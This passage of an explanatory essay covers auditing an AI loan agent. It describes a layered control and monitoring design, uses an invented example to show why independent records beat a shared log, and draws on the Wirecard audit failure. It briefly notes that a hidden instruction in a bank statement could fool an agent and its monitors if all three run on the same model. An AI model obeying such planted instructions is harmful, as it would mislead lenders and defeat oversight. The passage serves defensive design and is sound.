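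In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose building this combination into software. Controls beside each model would act within milliseconds, and a second layer would enforce the firm's policies. In a third layer, supervisors would run agents that look for dangerous patterns in anonymised data from many firms. Independent auditors would add a fourth. The design uses varied components so that an attacker who takes over a few doesn't control the rest. Kurshan and colleagues also warn that finance depends on a few outside models. If the lender's agent, its monitor and the supervisor's agent all used the same one, a hidden instruction in a bank statement might fool all three.

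Shared evidence is a similar weakness, and it affects human reviewers too. In an invented example, the agent produces 100 faults, 30 of which leave no trace in the log. Internal auditors using the log find 60% of the other 70, and outside reviewers using the same log find half of those the auditors missed. Both groups miss the 30 faults that left no trace, which a second set of records, including bank statements and the applicants' original documents, would reveal.

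| Evidence | Internal auditors alone | With outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The log only | 42 faults found | 56 |
| The log and a second set of records | 60 | 80 |

Internal auditors with better evidence find more faults than both groups together find with the log alone. Outside reviewers still find additional faults in each row, and they add more when the evidence is better.

Outside reviewers can miss serious problems when they rely on evidence from the company they are reviewing. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of cash on its books probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard was supposed to hold there, and had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

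KPMG, another accounting firm, did better. Wirecard's supervisory board hired it for a special investigation after press reports of fraud. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it couldn't confirm much of the company's business because it lacked the necessary records. Wirecard paid for that review too. KPMG had a narrower question than EY, and it treated missing evidence as a finding instead of accepting a substitute.

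Outside reviewers of the loan agent should do the same. They can use the internal auditors' work to save time, as auditing standards permit, but they should collect some evidence that nobody at the lender has handled. The bank can confirm the payments, the credit bureau can confirm what it sent the agent, and the model's provider may still have copies of the model calls. The reviewers can also call the bakery and ask how much it earns in a month.
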